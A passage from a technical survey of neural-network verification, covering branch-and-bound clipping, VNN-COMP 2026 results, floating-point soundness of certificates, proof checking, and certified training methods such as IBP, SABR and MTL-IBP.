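The relaxed version here clips each case after the split that creates it, so both new cases can use the parent's inequality. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the cases, but the time fell by only about a quarter. On NN4Sys, it halved the number of cases but still took longer than no clipping, because the work per case grew. The number of proved properties rose by one on ACAS Xu and did not change on the other benchmarks.

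Complete clipping helped more on three harder control problems. For one quadrotor model, α,β-CROWN without clipping had not finished after three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after 1.1 billion cases. For a larger region of states, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours.

CLIPPER, a program by Akinwande and colleagues, extends branch and bound to controllers that act repeatedly. It copies the network and the equations of motion once for each time step and treats the whole chain as one network. Over a box of states, it bounds every nonlinear equation above and below by planes. A split can then fix the state of one controller neuron or cut the box of states, which allows tighter planes in each branch. The linear bounds pass through several time steps, so they preserve dependencies that are lost when each step starts from a new enclosure.

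### What current verifiers can decide

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 verification contest, VNN-COMP. The regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries. On each benchmark, the best tool receives 100 points and the others a proportionate share, so the highest possible total is 2,400. The table lists the top six tools, as reported by Ladner and colleagues, and the main methods their developers describe.

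| Place | Tool | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | linear bounds, splits with β multipliers, cuts, integer programs for smaller networks |
| 2 | Vibecheck | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, integer programs, branch and bound on a GPU |
| 3 | PyRAT | zonotopes with input or neuron splits |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | linear bounds inside a logic solver that learns from closed cases |
| 5 | NNV | star sets, exact where feasible |
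| 6 | CORA | zonotopes with input and neuron splits together |

The winner is the same as in 2025, but Vibecheck is new. Its two developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. NeuralSAT uses a technique from solvers for logical formulas. When it closes a case, it records the combination of neuron states responsible and immediately closes any later case with the same combination.

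A verifier's place depends on how many benchmarks it entered as well as how well it did on them. SuperSimple, a minimal verifier that never splits, entered every benchmark and finished ninth, two places above the exact verifier nnenum, which entered 12. The scores are also relative to the best tool, so they don't show how many queries remain undecided on a benchmark.

Zhou and colleagues give a better measure of what remains to be proved. They compare the share of properties their verifier proved with the share that could still be true, which is an upper limit on what can be proved.

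| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Proved | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 65.5% | 84% |
| Tiny ImageNet (photographs) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 72% | 78.5% |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 61% | 100% |

The vision transformers have the largest gap despite having the fewest parameters, partly because the benchmark's designers left out the easy queries. The architecture also contributes, because no finite number of splits makes the products and softmax in attention layers linear. In the same experiment, clipping raised the share of proved transformer properties only from 59% to 61%.

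Some TLLVerifyBench networks have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so splitting the input box is still practical. VGGNet-16 has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. Its first layer alone contains about 3.2 million ReLUs, far too many for a full matrix of coefficients between hidden layers. How many of these ReLUs can be unstable depends on how many pixels vary. One pixel can affect at most 576 of them, because the layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, but if every pixel varies, all 3.2 million may be unstable. The contest has 18 queries on this network, with an average time limit of 20 minutes.

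### Language models

Language models are hard to verify because they use attention and are large. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes verifying them with CORA's zonotopes. These enclosures can leave true properties unproved. According to the paper, verifiers usually have this limitation so that they can scale to large networks.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports results for the full 124-million-parameter GPT-2. It aims to show that the model's most likely next token stays the same when the input changes slightly. The model scores 50,257 possible tokens, too many to compute derivatives for each, so the method computes derivatives for the 20 leading candidates, builds a zonotope from them and compares the candidates directly.

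The method is not sound as a verifier is, because it relies on a safety multiplier chosen by testing samples. With a multiplier of 1.5, it certified 54% of 50 samples at a radius of 0.002. Raising the multiplier to 2 lowered the share to 40% and eliminated the unsound results found in testing. After that change, 450 checks on GPT-2 and a much smaller model found no errors, but they covered only 150 distinct inputs and do not prove that the multiplier is large enough for any other input.

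## Checking that a certificate holds for the network as it runs

The soundness proofs so far treat the network as a function of real numbers and assume that the verifier calculates without error. In practice both the network and the verifier run in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of almost every operation. A certificate for a deployed classifier therefore depends on three claims, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

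- The method is sound, so its bound holds for the network over the real numbers.
- The verifier's own arithmetic did not push the computed bound past the true value.
- The bound also holds for the deployed program, which rounds in its own way.

### How rounding changes a margin

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits. Between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25 it can represent only even integers, so 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. Worked out from left to right, the sum

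s = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24

is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision, which has 53 digits. The order matters too, since single precision also gives 1 if the program subtracts before it adds.

If a margin equals 0.5 − s, its true value is −0.5, but a verifier that works from left to right in single precision gets 0.5 and wrongly certifies the input. If the margin is s − 0.5, its true value is 0.5, so a verifier can correctly certify the real-valued network. But a deployed program that works from left to right in single precision gets −0.5 and predicts the rival class.

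Trained networks rarely combine numbers of such different sizes. One rounding in single precision normally changes a result by at most about 6 parts in 100 million, which matters only if the margin is very small or many errors accumulate. But a search for the certified radius ends at a very small margin, because it raises ε until the bound almost reaches zero. The last digits of a published radius are therefore not very reliable.

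### Outward rounding

A verifier can keep its bounds valid despite rounding error by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 then lies in [2^24, 2^24 + 2], so s lies in [0, 2] and the margin 0.5 − s lies in [−1.5, 0.5]. The margin's lower bound is negative, so the verifier returns "unknown" instead of a false certificate.

This is easy to do for single operations but awkward for fast matrix libraries, which usually round to the nearest number and don't let the caller change the rounding mode. A verifier can instead run the ordinary multiplication and widen the result by a proved limit on its rounding error. Exact fractions avoid rounding but are far slower.

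Most leading tools do not account for floating-point rounding errors in their guarantees. LeCates and Wu write that Luna's guarantees, like those of existing state-of-the-art tools, hold "modulo floating-point rounding". α,β-CROWN can run in double precision, which makes these errors much smaller but does not bound them.

PyRAT is an exception. In the 2025 contest report by Kaulen and colleagues, its developers claimed floating-point soundness without restriction, but their description in the 2026 report by Ladner and colleagues limits the claim to CPUs. PyRAT ran on a machine with a GPU that year, so the claim may not cover all its contest results.

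Another exception is ERAN, whose GPU version, GPUPoly, allows for rounding in its linear bounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested GPUPoly on five image classifiers in single precision. It certified almost nothing on four of them, because its allowances for rounding used up the margins.

### Why a sound bound can miss the deployed output

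Suppose a verifier computes s with outward rounding but subtracts first. It gets the interval [1, 1], which is exact for the real-valued network, but a program that adds first outputs 0. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in 2025 that, in general, interval bounds that are sound for the real-valued network need not cover the outputs of a program that adds the same terms in another order. They also tested several well-known verifiers, and none gave bounds that covered every deployment. They designed the test networks to cause this failure, so the experiment shows that the guarantee can fail but not how often it fails on ordinary networks.

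Users can seldom control the order of addition. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads, and the split can change with the hardware or the library version. Manino, Farias and colleagues add in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that some fast convolution algorithms also give slightly different outputs. ONNX, the file format used to give contest tools their networks, does not record such details. Trying every order is impractical, since there are 34,459,425 ways to add just ten numbers two at a time, even if a + b and b + a count as the same.

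Verifiers also rearrange the arithmetic in ways that are valid over the real numbers but may be slightly wrong for the deployed program, which rounds as it computes. In the example network, a verifier merges the last layer and bounds 2.5 − h1 − h2, while the program computes h1 + 2.5 and 2·h1 + h2, rounds both and compares them. Linear bounds also cancel the x2 terms of h1 and h2, but the program rounds both neurons before it combines them.

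Counterexamples can fail for the same reason. Lecture slides from AFRITS (2023) describe a contest query on a network with five inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons. Five verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, each returned a counterexample, but none of these counterexamples violated the property when the network ran as compiled C code.

### How often rounding matters

Murray looked for false certificates from a certifier that seemed well protected against them. It computes with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness for real arithmetic. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant K, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance, and certifies an input if its margin exceeds K·ε. K usually overstates the true change, so the surplus might be expected to absorb any rounding in the network.

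A certificate can fail for the network as it runs. For each of three image classifiers, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs that the running network classifies differently even though the certifier had ruled this out. In single precision, the distances within these pairs ranged from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6, far too small to matter in practice. In half precision (16 bits), they reached 9 × 10^−3. At the radii normally used for these models, an attack on the certified test images found no false certificates in single precision.

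Murray then altered the weights of the MNIST model so that its rounding errors grew about a millionfold while its certificates hardly changed. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 0.3, and the attack refuted 24 of these certificates. On a CIFAR-10 model altered in the same way, the attack refuted 370 certificates, 7.9% of those issued. More false certificates may exist, because the attack does not search exhaustively.

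So rounding is probably a minor concern for a network that its own developers trained normally and run in single precision at the usual radii, but it is serious if the network comes from someone with a reason to deceive the verifier. Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal the problem in that case.

### Making the guarantee cover the program

One remedy is to fix the precision and order of every operation and have the verifier follow them exactly. Interval bounds with outward rounding then contain the program's outputs, by induction over the operations. For addition, if the intervals contain the program's two operands, the sum of their lower ends, rounded down, is at most the program's rounded sum, and the same reasoning applies to the upper ends. The argument holds for plain interval arithmetic in the program's own order, but not for linear bounds, which rearrange the terms. A fixed order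 may also rule out the fastest libraries.

Fixed-point arithmetic stores numbers as integers with a fixed scale, and integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 2^14 in size, so a signed 32-bit total can add more than 130,000 of them without overflowing. However, converting a trained network to 8-bit integers changes its weights, and the program still rounds when it rescales each layer's result. A certificate for the original network therefore does not carry over, and the verifier has to analyse the integer network, including the rescaling.

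#### Adding a proved error term

A third remedy keeps the bound for the real-valued network and adds a limit on how far the program can depart from it. For a sum of n products w_i·x_i, a standard result in numerical analysis limits the rounding error to

γ·Σ|w_i·x_i|, with γ = nu/(1 − nu),

where u is 2^−24 in single precision. It holds for every order of addition, provided that the program rounds each operation to the nearest number and no value becomes too large or too small for the format. With 3,072 inputs, γ is about 0.00018. If the weights have an average size of 0.1 and the pixels an average value of 0.5, the sum of absolute products is about 154 and the error is at most 0.028. Typical errors are much smaller, but a guarantee has to allow for the worst case.

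Later layers inherit these errors and add their own. Let D_j be a proved limit on the total difference between the program's margin over rival j and the real-valued margin, valid at every input in the box. If L_j is a sound lower bound on the real-valued margin, the certification test becomes

L_j > D_j for every rival j.

In the example network at ε = 1, both exact minimum margins are 0.5, and single-precision rounding cannot change either by more than about 10^−6, so the certificate also holds for the program.

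Murray worked out such limits for Lipschitz certification and conditions that rule out overflow. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the earlier searches had refuted. It took milliseconds per input on a CPU. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's behaviour in double precision before deployment recovered most of them.

The method applies only to activations that a computer evaluates without rounding, such as ReLU, so it excludes sigmoid and tanh. It also certifies Euclidean balls instead of boxes. An MNIST image has 784 coordinates, so the largest box that fits in a ball of radius 0.3 has radius 0.3/√784, or about 0.011.

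#### Verifying the code

The most direct remedy is to verify the program that will run. Software verifiers already model floating-point operations in C code, and neural network code contains errors for them to find. Manino and colleagues give the example of the SoftSign activation, x/(|x| + 1). Over the real numbers, it never decreases as x grows. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.0000029.

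A benchmark of 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters, tested eight software verifiers. The correct answer to each query was known in advance, either from how the query was constructed or from exhaustive testing. On average, the verifiers answered 11% of queries correctly and 3% incorrectly, and gave no verdict on the other 86%, so about one verdict in five was wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying code for the mathematical functions they lacked made little difference. These figures may soon be out of date, since an earlier version of the benchmark led to large improvements in most tools between 2023 and 2024. For now, software verification is practical for small components but not for an image classifier.

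### Programming errors

A verifier is a large program, and a bug in it can produce a false certificate even when the reported margin is far larger than any rounding error. In the 2023 contest, Marabou reported proving every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, but the results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. No other tool had found a counterexample to any of these properties, so the contest could not expose the error.

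*SoundnessBench* (Zhou et al., 2025) can expose such errors because its queries have counterexamples planted through a special training method. The benchmark varies the architecture, activation function and input data. If a verifier certifies one of these queries, its developers can use the stored counterexample to find where a bound first excludes a value that the network produces. The benchmark exposed bugs in state-of-the-art verifiers. Passing it is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because an error may affect only layers or settings that the benchmark does not include.

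For another contest benchmark, SAT ReLU, the designer generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable logical formulas and turned each into a ReLU network, much as the NP-hardness proof does. Only the networks built from satisfiable formulas have counterexamples. Because the correct answers are known, the benchmark can reveal both false proofs and false reports of a violation.

Developers can also test bounds without knowing a network's true ranges, by running the network on sample inputs and checking that every neuron's value lies within its computed interval. A value clearly outside the interval reveals a bug, even if the final verdict is right. The verifier ACT includes such a check, according to its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues.

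### What the contest's error counts measure

Until 2026, the contest accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the query's conditions. One tool could therefore prove the original property while another found a counterexample that was valid only because of this tolerance, and both answers would count as correct.

Under the 2026 rules, which Ladner and colleagues set out, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the stated region. The organisers then run the network on it with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If the outputs meet the conditions exactly, the counterexample is correct and overrules any tool that claimed a proof. If they miss by at most 10^−4, the tool that found it still receives full points, but its answer cannot be used against another tool.

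At ε = 1.24999 the example network is robust, with a minimum margin of 0.00002 over class 2. The input (1.25, 0) gives a tie but lies outside the box, so the organisers would reject it. The input (1.24999, 0) lies inside the box and misses the output condition by 0.00002. A tool that reported this input as a counterexample would receive full points, even though no counterexample exists, and a tool that proved robustness would not lose any points. The organisers acknowledge that even an exact match depends on ONNX Runtime's rounding.

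The contest report gives a single count per tool of "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The table shows these counts for selected tools, along with the number of queries each tool solved in the regular track.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
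| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | none listed | 955 |

The last column counts false proofs together with missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs are much more serious because they could lead someone to rely on an unsafe network. Agate's developer attributes its poor performance partly to a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid, so many of its 955 errors are probably not false proofs. The errors for NeuralSAT and nnenum could be mostly false proofs or mostly invalid counterexamples.

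A low error count does not prove soundness either. SobolBox, which is unsound by design, has only two errors. A false proof is normally detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample to the same query. The organisers list using known answers as ground truth among their ideas for future contests, so even a false proof on SoundnessBench may not have been penalised in 2026.

The same caution applies to Vibecheck, a verifier built with Claude Code. Its developers describe it as "vibe-coded" and say they mostly used the model Opus 4.8. It entered every benchmark, including SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU, and does not appear in the error table. This is a good result for such a new program, but it is evidence only about the contest's queries. The developers' contest entry lists the program's methods but not its tests, and refers readers to a blog post by Stanley Bak for the development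 process. A user who cannot inspect all of a verifier's code needs some other way to check its answers, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

### Proofs that another program can check

A user can check a counterexample by running the network. A proof-producing verifier makes the answer "holds" checkable too, by writing out a proof that no counterexample exists, which a much smaller program then checks. If that program is correct, it will reject a false proof even when the verifier has errors.

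For ReLU networks, the proof can be the branch-and-bound tree and a short calculation for each closed case. The calculation relies on Farkas' lemma, by which a set of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when some combination of them with non-negative multipliers gives a contradiction such as 0.5 ≤ 0.

Take the example network at ε = 1 and the case in which both neurons are active. There h1 + h2 = 2·x1, so a counterexample for class 2 would have to satisfy

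- 2.5 − 2·x1 ≤ 0, because the margin is not positive;
- x1 − 1 ≤ 0, because the input lies in the box.

Multiplying the lower inequality by 2 and adding it to the upper one gives 0.5 ≤ 0, so the proof for this case consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. Finding multipliers can require a linear-programming solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, which the checker can do with exact fractions.

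The checker also has to confirm that the cases cover the whole box, which it does by checking that each split divides a case into z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 for the same neuron. If a closed case relies on the upper line of an unstable neuron, the proof must also justify the interval that determines the line, because otherwise the checker would miss an error in the interval.

The checker may also have bugs, though it is a far smaller program than a verifier. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker based on Farkas' lemma, using a language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved it sound. Users then have to trust the theorem prover and the statement of what it proved, but not the verifier that produced the proof being checked.

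Such tools also make it safer to use AI in verification. Murray used Claude Code and ChatGPT to develop proofs in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Murray also audited the definitions, axioms and main theorem statements. The certifier that ran the experiments is a separate Python program without a formal proof, so a bug there could still produce a false certificate.

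Proof files can become very large. A search that ends after 1.1 billion cases, like the quadrotor example above, would produce a file of about 110 gigabytes even at 100 bytes per case. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring proofs from contest tools as a longer-term goal. Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the real-valued network, so the deployed program still needs an error term or one of the other remedies.

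### Before relying on a certificate

Someone who receives a certificate can check several things without repeating the whole analysis:

- Compare the verified network file with the one in the product, including the input scaling. Converting the weights to fewer bits after verification creates a different network.
- Ask for the proved lower bound on each margin as well as the verdict. A bound of 0.5 usually leaves room for rounding, but a bound of 10^−6 may not.
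- Find out which precision the verifier used, whether it rounded outwards, and whether its developers' soundness claim covers the hardware it ran on.
- Attack the deployed program itself, within the stated box. A single misclassified input overturns the certificate for that program.
- Repeat the query with a verifier that uses different code. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both take their bounds from auto_LiRPA, so their agreement would not rule out a bug in that library.
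- If the verifier can write a proof, run an independent checker on it and confirm that the checker read the same network and the same box.

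## Certified accuracy on a test set, and training networks to raise it

A certificate covers one input box. To describe a whole classifier, researchers run the same query around every image in a test set and report the share they can certify. This certified accuracy depends on the network, but also on the verifier and its time limit.

### Counting the verdicts

A typical evaluation takes each test image through the same steps:

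1. Run the network on the unchanged image. If the predicted class is wrong, the image is its own counterexample and the query ends.
2. Attack the image, usually with PGD. If the attack finds a counterexample, the query ends here too.
3. Compute bounds with fast methods such as IBP and CROWN, and certify the image if every margin has a lower bound above zero.
4. Run branch and bound on the images that remain, until it finds a proof or a counterexample or reaches the time limit.
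5. Divide the number of certified images by the size of the whole test set.

Let C be the certified share and U the share that is still undecided at the time limit. The true robust accuracy R is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the box. If the verifier makes no errors, then

C ≤ R ≤ C + U,

because every certified image is robust, and every image outside the two groups has a known counterexample.

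A benchmark from the 2026 verification contest shows how wide this range can be. Its designer, Konstantin Kaulen, trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table below, CNN-7 is a seven-layer convolutional network, the usual architecture in this research, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. The accuracies and timeouts come from the report by Ladner and colleagues, and the last column adds the timeouts to the certified share.

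| Images and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Range of true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04 to 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28 to 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49 to 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60 to 35.92% |
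| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81 to 30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35 to 32.36% |

At ε = 2/255 the standard CNN-7 has certified accuracy 5.76 percentage points higher than the wide one, but the two ranges overlap. The standard network could be more robust by up to 12.34 points, or the wide one by up to 8.57. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, so the table does not show which network is more robust in any of the three settings, only which one a user can prove robust on more test images in 1,000 seconds per image.

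These ranges are correct only if timeouts count as not certified. The contest report does not specify this, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) defines certified accuracy as the share of test inputs that complete verification proves robust, so a query that times out does not count. If the 66.04% did include timeouts, the proved share would be 59.46%.

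The denominator also affects the result. Dividing by the correctly classified images alone would turn 66.04% into 79.05%.

The choice of verifier can affect certified accuracy more than the differences between networks. For one configuration of MTL-IBP, a training method described below, the published certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 is 51.35% with fast incomplete bounds and 63.24% with branch and bound. Comparing results between papers is fair only if both used a similar verifier and time limit.

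Long time limits use a lot of computation. The six networks in the table had 2,994 timeouts in total, which took at least 830 hours without settling any query. Kaulen and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, limits of 100 and 1,000 seconds led to the same conclusions about which training settings were best. For the MTL-IBP networks at ε = 2/255, the shorter limit cut verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. They suggest training networks that are quick to verify instead of raising time limits to certify a few more images.

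The contest uses only 60 of the 60,000 queries. For each network, Kaulen drew two queries that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took longer and three that timed out. Because the queries were chosen by solving time, the share a tool solves on this benchmark does not estimate any network's certified accuracy.

### Why ordinary training yields few certificates

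Image classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss. For an input whose margins over the rival classes are m_j, the loss is

ℓ(m) = ln(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j)).

The loss is close to zero when every margin is large. Ordinary training evaluates the loss only at the training images, so it does nothing directly to keep the margins positive in the rest of each box. Many images then have counterexamples in their boxes, and no sound verifier can certify them.

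Adversarial training deals with this problem by running an attack such as PGD on each training image and minimising the loss at the input the attack finds. The resulting networks resist attacks much better but are still hard to certify. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a CNN-7 this way for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. It classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under a strong attack, but their verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, certified none of the first ten, so they list its certified accuracy as approximately zero.

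Ten images are a small sample. Even if the verifier could certify a quarter of the test set, it would fail on all ten images in about one of every 18 random samples. But the result was the same for all ten adversarially trained networks in the benchmark, so a very low certified accuracy is plausible. The true robust accuracy of this CNN-7 could still be anywhere up to 72.41%.

Unstable neurons contribute to the difficulty because each adds relaxation error and may require a split. Mao and colleagues estimated the number of unstable neurons by evaluating 50 random inputs from each box and counting the neurons that switched between active and inactive. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, a network trained with IBP had about a third as many unstable neurons as one trained with EDAC, an advanced form of adversarial training. Sampling can miss unstable neurons, but for networks trained with bounds, the estimates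 were close to the proven upper limits computed with IBP.

### Training on the worst-case logits

Certified training puts a verifier's bounds into the loss. In its simplest form, the program uses IBP to compute a lower bound L_j on each margin over the box, then minimises V = ℓ(L) instead of the loss at the image. Cross-entropy falls whenever a margin rises, so V is at least as high as the loss at any input in the box. The loss A at an input found by an attack is at most the worst loss in the box. Hence

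A ≤ worst loss in the box ≤ V.

Adversarial training minimises the lower end of this chain, and certified training minimises the upper end. Every step of IBP is an addition, a multiplication, an absolute value or a maximum, so automatic differentiation can compute how V changes with each weight.

In the example network at ε = 1, both margins at the reference input are 2.5, and the ordinary loss is 0.152. The worst input is (1, −1), where both margins are 0.5 and the loss is 0.794. IBP with merged margins gives lower bounds of −1.5 and 0.5, so V is 1.806. More than half of V comes from loose bounds.

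In a deep network with random initial weights, this excess is enormous, because the intervals grow by a large factor in every layer. A ten-class network that gives every class the same logit has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, for any input box. If V starts far above this value, the easiest way to reduce it is to shrink the weights until the network hardly responds to its input.

Gowal and colleagues therefore started with ε = 0 and raised it to its final value over hundreds of passes through the training data. Over the same period they moved from the ordinary loss to the IBP loss by minimising

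κ·ℓ(m(x⁰)) + (1 − κ)·V,

with κ falling from 1 to 0. Shi and colleagues shortened the schedule with smaller initial weights, an extra penalty that limits the growth of the intervals, and batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training. Later methods based on IBP use the same techniques.

### CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP

CROWN-IBP tightens the bounds in the loss by adding one backward substitution to IBP. During training, it gradually changes from these linear bounds to plain IBP bounds, using the average

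L_j = β·L_j(CROWN-IBP) + (1 − β)·L_j(IBP),

where β is usually 1 at first and falls towards 0. The average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so the loss remains an upper bound throughout. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of each margin, which reduces the computation by a factor equal to the number of classes.

SABR, introduced in *Certified Training* (2022), applies IBP to a smaller box. For some fraction λ between 0 and 1, it takes two steps:

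1. Attack within radius (1 − λ)ε of the image and call the result x′.
2. Compute the IBP loss on the box of radius λε around x′.

The smaller box always lies inside the full one and has narrower intervals, so IBP accumulates less error. On the example network with ε = 1 and λ = 0.2, an attack within radius 0.8 can find (0.8, −0.8). The smaller box around this point has x1 between 0.6 and 1 and x2 between −1 and −0.6. IBP gives h1 the interval [0, 0.4] and h2 the interval [1.2, 2]. The margin bounds are 0.1 and 0.5, and the loss is 0.921.

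*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) notes that the SABR loss is not a sound upper bound, because the worst input may lie outside the small box. If the attack starts at (0, 0.5), it can get stuck at (0.8, 0.8), which gives a SABR loss of 0.664, below the true worst loss of 0.794. The trained network can still receive valid certificates because a sound verifier checks it after training.

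MTL-IBP uses both ends of the chain. Its loss is

(1 − w)·A + w·V,

where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. With w = 0 this is adversarial training, and with w = 1 it is IBP training. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023) calls a loss expressive if a single parameter moves it continuously from one end to the other without the loss ever falling. The same paper describes CC-IBP, which averages the margins before computing the loss. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds that of MTL-IBP. In the example with w = 0.5, CC-IBP gives 1.180 and MTL-IBP 1.300.

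| Loss for the example network at ε = 1 | Margins or bounds for classes 2 and 3 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2.5 and 2.5 | 0.152 |
| attack, at the worst input | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.794 |
| MTL-IBP, w = 0.1 | weighted sum of the attack and IBP losses | 0.896 |
| SABR, λ = 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.5 | 0.921 |
| CROWN-IBP, flat lower line, β = 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 1.180 |
| IBP | −1.5 and 0.5 | 1.806 |

TAPS also combines IBP and PGD, but it uses IBP for the first part of the network and PGD for the rest. IBP overestimates the possible change and PGD underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

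### The paradox of certified training

Tighter relaxations often make worse training losses, even though they penalize the network less for inputs and neuron values that cannot occur. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) reports that networks trained with IBP have higher certified and ordinary accuracy than those trained with more precise methods such as DeepPoly.

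*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) attributes this to the continuity and sensitivity of a relaxation, as distinct from its tightness. Training repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and this works badly if the loss jumps or has many local minima.

CROWN's rule for the lower line can produce such a jump. Suppose we add a small bias b to the first neuron's pre-activation in the example network, so that at ε = 1 it ranges over [b − 2, b + 2]. If b is just below zero, the rule selects the slope 0, and the lower bound on the margin over class 3 is about 0.5. At b = 0 the rule switches to the slope 1, and the bound drops to −0.5. The loss rises from about 1.18 to 1.46, although the network has hardly changed. The derivative just below b = 0 does not reflect this jump. IBP has no such switch, so its bounds change continuously with the weights.

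Removing the jumps is difficult because, as *On the Paradox of Certified Training* reports, changing a relaxation to improve one of the three properties often makes another worse. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing* proposes smoothing the loss itself, so that training can use a tight relaxation. Mao and colleagues reviewed this work and still found IBP the most effective approximation for training.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* offers another part of the explanation. Training on the IBP loss raises tightness, the ratio of the exact output radius to the IBP radius. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) note in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* that training without IBP does not have this effect.

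The two explanations are compatible. The jumps help explain why tight relaxations are hard to train with, and the change in the weights explains how training with a loose one can still produce certifiable networks.

The constraint on the weights also limits what the network can learn. In the CTBENCH experiments at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy consistently had the lowest tightness, close to zero. At large radii the pattern was less clear, and networks with similar tightness could differ considerably in certified accuracy. If the box is small, branch and bound can make up for loose bounds after training, and a weaker constraint leaves the network more accurate, so high tightness is not a goal in itself.

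The paradox does not hold for every pair of methods. After careful tuning by Kaulen and colleagues, CROWN-IBP reached a certified accuracy of 60.94% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255, IBP did better, with 35.35% compared with 34.41% for CROWN-IBP. CROWN-IBP still takes its hidden-layer intervals from IBP, so its success at the smaller radius does not show that tight relaxations in general train well.

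### How much of the progress came from tuning

Papers on certified training usually compare a new method with published figures for older ones, which may have used shorter training, a weaker verifier or less carefully chosen settings. Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods in a single program, with the same architecture and verifier, and tuned each one systematically. They also corrected errors in how earlier programs handled batch normalisation.

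The table gives certified accuracy in per cent before and after this work. The last two columns show MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in percentage points.

| Benchmark | IBP, published | IBP, retuned | MTL-IBP, published | MTL-IBP, retuned | Lead, published | Lead, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95 | 98.26 | 98.38 | 98.37 | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10 | 93.80 | 93.62 | 93.90 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
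| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85 | 55.99 | 63.24 | 64.41 | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97 | 35.28 | 35.44 | 35.41 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87 | 19.82 | 26.09 | 27.73 | 8.22 | 7.91 |

On MNIST and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, better tuning of the old method removed most of the newer method's lead, leaving a gap of 10 to 13 images out of 10,000. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, the lead shrank only slightly, so most of the improvement at these small radii comes from the newer method itself and not from differences in tuning.

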